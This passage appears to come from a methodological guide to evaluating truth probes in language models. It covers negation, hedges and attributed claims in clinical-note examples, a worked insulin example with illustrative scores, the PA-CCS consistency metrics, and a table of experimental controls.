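| Hedge | Leg swelling, possibly from a clot | Has leg swelling | True | Possible leg swelling (neither) |
| Someone else's condition | The patient's mother has asthma | Has asthma | Neither | The patient, like her mother, has asthma (true) |
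| Someone else's report | A friend says that the patient has epilepsy | Has epilepsy | Neither | Tests confirm what a friend says, that the patient has epilepsy (true) |
| Hypothetical | Return if a fever develops | Has a fever | Neither | Return if the fever gets worse (true) |
| Silence | Nothing about fever | Has a fever | Neither | The same note with "No fever" (false) |

A sentence with a double negation should be paired with one that has a single negation, so that the two differ only in the number of negations. Some double negatives are not affirmations. For example, "The scan did not rule out a clot" contains two negative expressions but doesn't establish whether there is a clot, so its label is "neither".

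A single label can't capture hedges of different strengths. A researcher could write notes that call pneumonia definite, probable, possible or unlikely, and check how often the scores fall in that order. For facts the model has already learned, each hedge should also appear with both true and false claims. Reporting the average score along with the AUROC then shows whether a hedge only shifts the scores or also affects how well they rank true claims above false ones. Fajardo's accuracy figures couldn't show this.

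Real notes mix these categories. Stinard gives an example sentence in which the patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. Based on this sentence, "The patient has chest pain" is false and "The patient has high lipids" is true, though this is only implied. The sentence leaves open whether the patient has had a heart attack.

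People need to check the labels, even for simple items. In Stinard's benchmark, the expected answers to eight questions attributed a disease to the patient, although the information came from the family history section. Three physicians who rated answers to the benchmark's questions agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If the annotators can't agree on an item, a wrong answer on it is only weak evidence that the probe is at fault.

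### A worked example with insulin

The next table applies the procedure to one fact about what a drug treats. The expected answers apply to the whole sentence. The probe scores are invented to show what different faults would look like.

| | Sentence | Expected answer | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insulin treats diabetes | True | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Insulin treats asthma | False | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
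| 3 | Insulin does not treat asthma | True | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 4 | Insulin does not treat diabetes | False | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | It is not true that insulin does not treat diabetes | True | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 6 | Insulin possibly treats asthma | False, if "possibly" refers to established medical knowledge | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 7 | Ann says that insulin treats diabetes | Neither, since we know nothing about Ann | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
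| 8 | Sam takes insulin for diabetes | Neither, since we know nothing about Sam | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, probes A and B both classify four of the first six sentences correctly, but they have different faults.

Probe A gives high scores to every sentence that links insulin with diabetes, whatever else the sentence contains. It therefore ranks the two denials backwards, an error called inversion. It gets the double negation right, but only because two negations cancel and leave the sentence with the same truth value as its embedded claim. Double negations are therefore informative only for a probe that has already passed on single ones.

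Probe B scores the true denial above the false one (0.30 against 0.03), so its scores contain some information about whether negated sentences are true. But it scores all denials so low that the true one ranks below the false statement "Insulin treats asthma". A separate cut-off for negated statements would classify sentences 3 and 4 correctly, but it might not work for sentence 5, because the second negation has apparently lowered the score further.

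Probe C handles single negation well but fails on sentence 5. It may be reversing the score whenever a sentence contains "not", regardless of how many negations there are or what they apply to. If so, it should also fail on the pseudo-negations and the items with two findings.

Probe C's score of 0.45 for sentence 6 looks like a response to the hedge, but this needs checking with "Insulin possibly treats diabetes". If the hedge lowers that sentence's score from 0.95 to around 0.55, "possibly" moves the scores of both true and false claims towards the middle. If the score stays at 0.95, the word may only raise low scores. Probes A and B give sentence 6 nearly the same score as sentence 2, so the hedge seems to have little effect on them.

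Sentences 7 and 8 also need matching versions that mention asthma. If a probe scores "Ann says that insulin treats asthma" much lower than sentence 7, it is responding to the claim rather than to whether Ann made it. The high scores for sentence 8 could come from the association between the words "insulin" and "diabetes". If so, "Sam takes insulin for asthma" should score low. Sentence 8 uses only familiar words, which avoids the problem that a probe could detect invented names by their strangeness.

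A single fact can't establish any of this. A probe with random scores would rank sentence 3 above sentence 4 half the time, but would do so for ten independent facts in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. A test should use hundreds of facts and calculate error margins by resampling whole facts rather than individual sentences, because sentences built from the same fact aren't independent.

### Polarity-Aware CCS

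The tests so far require labelled statements. Sadiekh and colleagues developed a partial alternative called Polarity-Aware CCS (PA-CCS), which checks whether the scores of a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe are consistent across a statement and its opposite. It adds "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four inputs. One of their pairs is about women in leadership roles:

| Input | Text |
|---|---|
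| x⁺ | Women excel in leadership roles. Yes |
| x⁻ | Women excel in leadership roles. No |
| x̄⁺ | Women are not suited for leadership roles. Yes |
| x̄⁻ | Women are not suited for leadership roles. No |

The bar marks the harmful statement. The researchers train a linear CCS probe at each layer and use its four scores to calculate two measures. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both:

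CI = p(x⁺) · p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻) · p(x̄⁻)

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, and gives "No" 0.15 and 0.12. The index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.766, a strong contradiction. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.198, which indicates that the probe separates the two statements well.

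The second measure, Polar Consistency (PC), uses the fact that accepting a statement should go with rejecting its opposite. It first calculates two differences:

Δ₁ = p(x⁺) − p(x̄⁺) and Δ₂ = p(x̄⁻) − p(x⁻)

Both are positive if the probe favours the safe statement and negative if it favours the harmful one. Then

PC = ½ [(p(x⁺) − p(x̄⁻))² + (p(x⁻) − p(x̄⁺))²] · sign(Δ₁) · sign(Δ₂).

This formula comes from the conference version of the paper. In the extended version, the last factor is the sign of p(x̄⁻) − p(x̄⁻), which is always zero, so every PC would be zero. The conference formula reproduces all four PC values in the paper's table of simulated cases, so it is almost certainly the intended one. The code is public, so anyone who reuses the measure can check which version it computes.

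| Simulated case | PC | CI | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | p(x̄⁺) | p(x̄⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| "Inverted" | −0.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| No polarity | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Despite its name, PC is best when it is close to zero. The first two cases have nearly the same values, although the probe favours opposite statements in each, so the two measures can't detect a probe that gets everything backwards. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, which requires labels. Their "inverted" case describes a probe that agrees with both a statement and its opposite, which is different from the inversion of a truth probe.

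The sign of PC is less informative than the paper suggests, and a large PC of either sign is a warning. CCS training pushes the "Yes" and "No" scores for each statement towards a sum of 1. When the scores sum to 1, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal, so PC can't be negative, however contradictory the probe is. In the example with a CI of 0.766, PC is +0.53. The simulated "inverted" case has a negative PC only because its scores for the harmful statement add up to 1.30.

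A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a PC of 0 and a CI of 0.5, so a good PC alone doesn't show that a probe is informative. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, layers that separated safe and harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy had a median CI of 0.41, closer to the uninformative 0.5 than to the ideal 0.17.

Because PA-CCS uses harmful and safe statements instead of facts, a probe could score well by detecting hostility or social approval. To test truth, a researcher could replace these statements with factual pairs such as "Insulin treats diabetes" and "Insulin does not treat diabetes", with the affirmative statement true in half of the pairs and false in the rest.

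### Replacing "not" with "ttt"

Sadiekh and colleagues' main control replaces "not" with "ttt" and keeps the labels, which should reduce accuracy only for probes that rely on the meaning of "not". In the larger models, the replacement changed PC by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322, while pairs made with "not" differed from pairs made by rephrasing by only 0.030 and 0.073. Other replacements, including "moo", "urm", "432" and a row of slashes, also reduced accuracy wherever it had been at least 62.5%. One fine-tuned DeBERTa model kept similar patterns with and without "not". The paper describes that model's representations as robust, but by the control's logic, a probe that does equally well without "not" probably relies on something else.

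Three features of the study weaken the control. The researchers selected layers for their high accuracy, so some decline was likely by chance. They also appear to have trained a new probe for each dataset, so differences between the probes could explain the change in accuracy. Finally, "ttt" removes the negation but also makes the sentence strange, and that strangeness alone could reduce accuracy.

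A fixed probe and a second replacement word would help with the last two. Zhou and colleagues used "indeed" as the affirmative counterpart of "not" in their prompts. "Insulin does indeed treat asthma" has the same structure as the denial and is ordinary English, so it should score about as low as "Insulin treats asthma". If "indeed" leaves the plain scores unchanged and "ttt" disturbs them, the strangeness of "ttt" is responsible.

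### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

| Control | What to do | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Train the probe on a model with random weights | The model learned this distinction, when the classifier could have found it in any activations |
| Shuffled labels | Repeat the whole search for the best layer with shuffled labels | The probe found truth, when searching many layers produced a lucky score |
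| Text likelihood | Rank the same sentences by the probability the model gives them | The probe detects truth, when it detects how probable the text is |
| Cue words | Predict the labels from words such as "not" and "possibly" alone | The model combined the cue with the claim, when the cue gave the answer away |
| "Ttt" and "indeed" | Replace "not" and keep the probe fixed | The probe responds to negation, when it responds to an extra word |
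| Held-out cues | Train with "not" and test with "without", "denies" and "afebrile" | The probe handles negation, when it handles one word |
| Unrelated note | Put a note about something else before the claim | The probe responds to what the note reports, when any preceding text shifts the score |

Bao and colleagues' random-weights result is an example of a reassuring outcome, but that control can't replace the others. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* found that trained models represent polarity very clearly, so if polarity correlates with the labels, a probe can use polarity and still pass the random-weights control.

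Such correlations can be strong. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) examined logic problems in which a hypothesis either follows from a text or contradicts it. On the ProofWriter test, a rule that predicts a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation is right 94.5% of the time. It is right 86.4% and 77.3% of the time on two other tests, and between 50% and 60% on the rest. The same rule is easy to apply to any set of probe statements. In the main "not" dataset of Sadiekh and colleagues, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so calling every statement with "not" harmful would be right about 53% of the time.

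Text from real documents needs a broader baseline. Tan and Blanco trained a simple classifier to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. It was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The text around a sentence therefore contains some information about whether it is negated, so a baseline for clinical notes should use all the text given to the model.

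A stricter test uses items where the obvious cue points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which abilities a question requires. On 220 questions with misleading wording, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, while three classifiers that used only the text scored about 62%. For negation, suitable items include pseudo-negations and true denials in a dataset where most denials are false.

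Testing a probe on cues held out of its training is particularly important for clinical use. Tan and Blanco's 214 expressions include single words, phrases, and words with a negative prefix or suffix, so a researcher could train on single words and test on the other two groups. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* sensibly used varied negations instead of a single template, but a probe trained on varied negations still needs to be tested on cues it has never seen.

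*How High Is 0.6?* proposes a way to combine a probe's score with its baseline. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, such as the cue words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The study then calculates

share of the available gain = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one of its experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the probe still recovered as large a share of the available information as before. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe covered 0.78 of the range between them before the change and 0.82 after it. On its own, the drop in score would look like a loss of information inside the model.

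Hedged sentences probably have a lower ceiling than plain ones, because people disagree about what "possible" means. A probe that scores lower on hedges than on denials may therefore be equally close to the ceiling on both. The formula doesn't work when the floor is far below chance, which happens when a words-only classifier learns from plain statements and then ranks negated ones backwards. The study recommends reporting the raw scores in such cases.

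None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe detects. Testing that requires intervening on the activations, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did in their steering test for sAwMIL. An equivalent test for hedges and omissions would shift the activation towards "neither" and check whether the model stops giving a firm answer about the patient's pneumonia.
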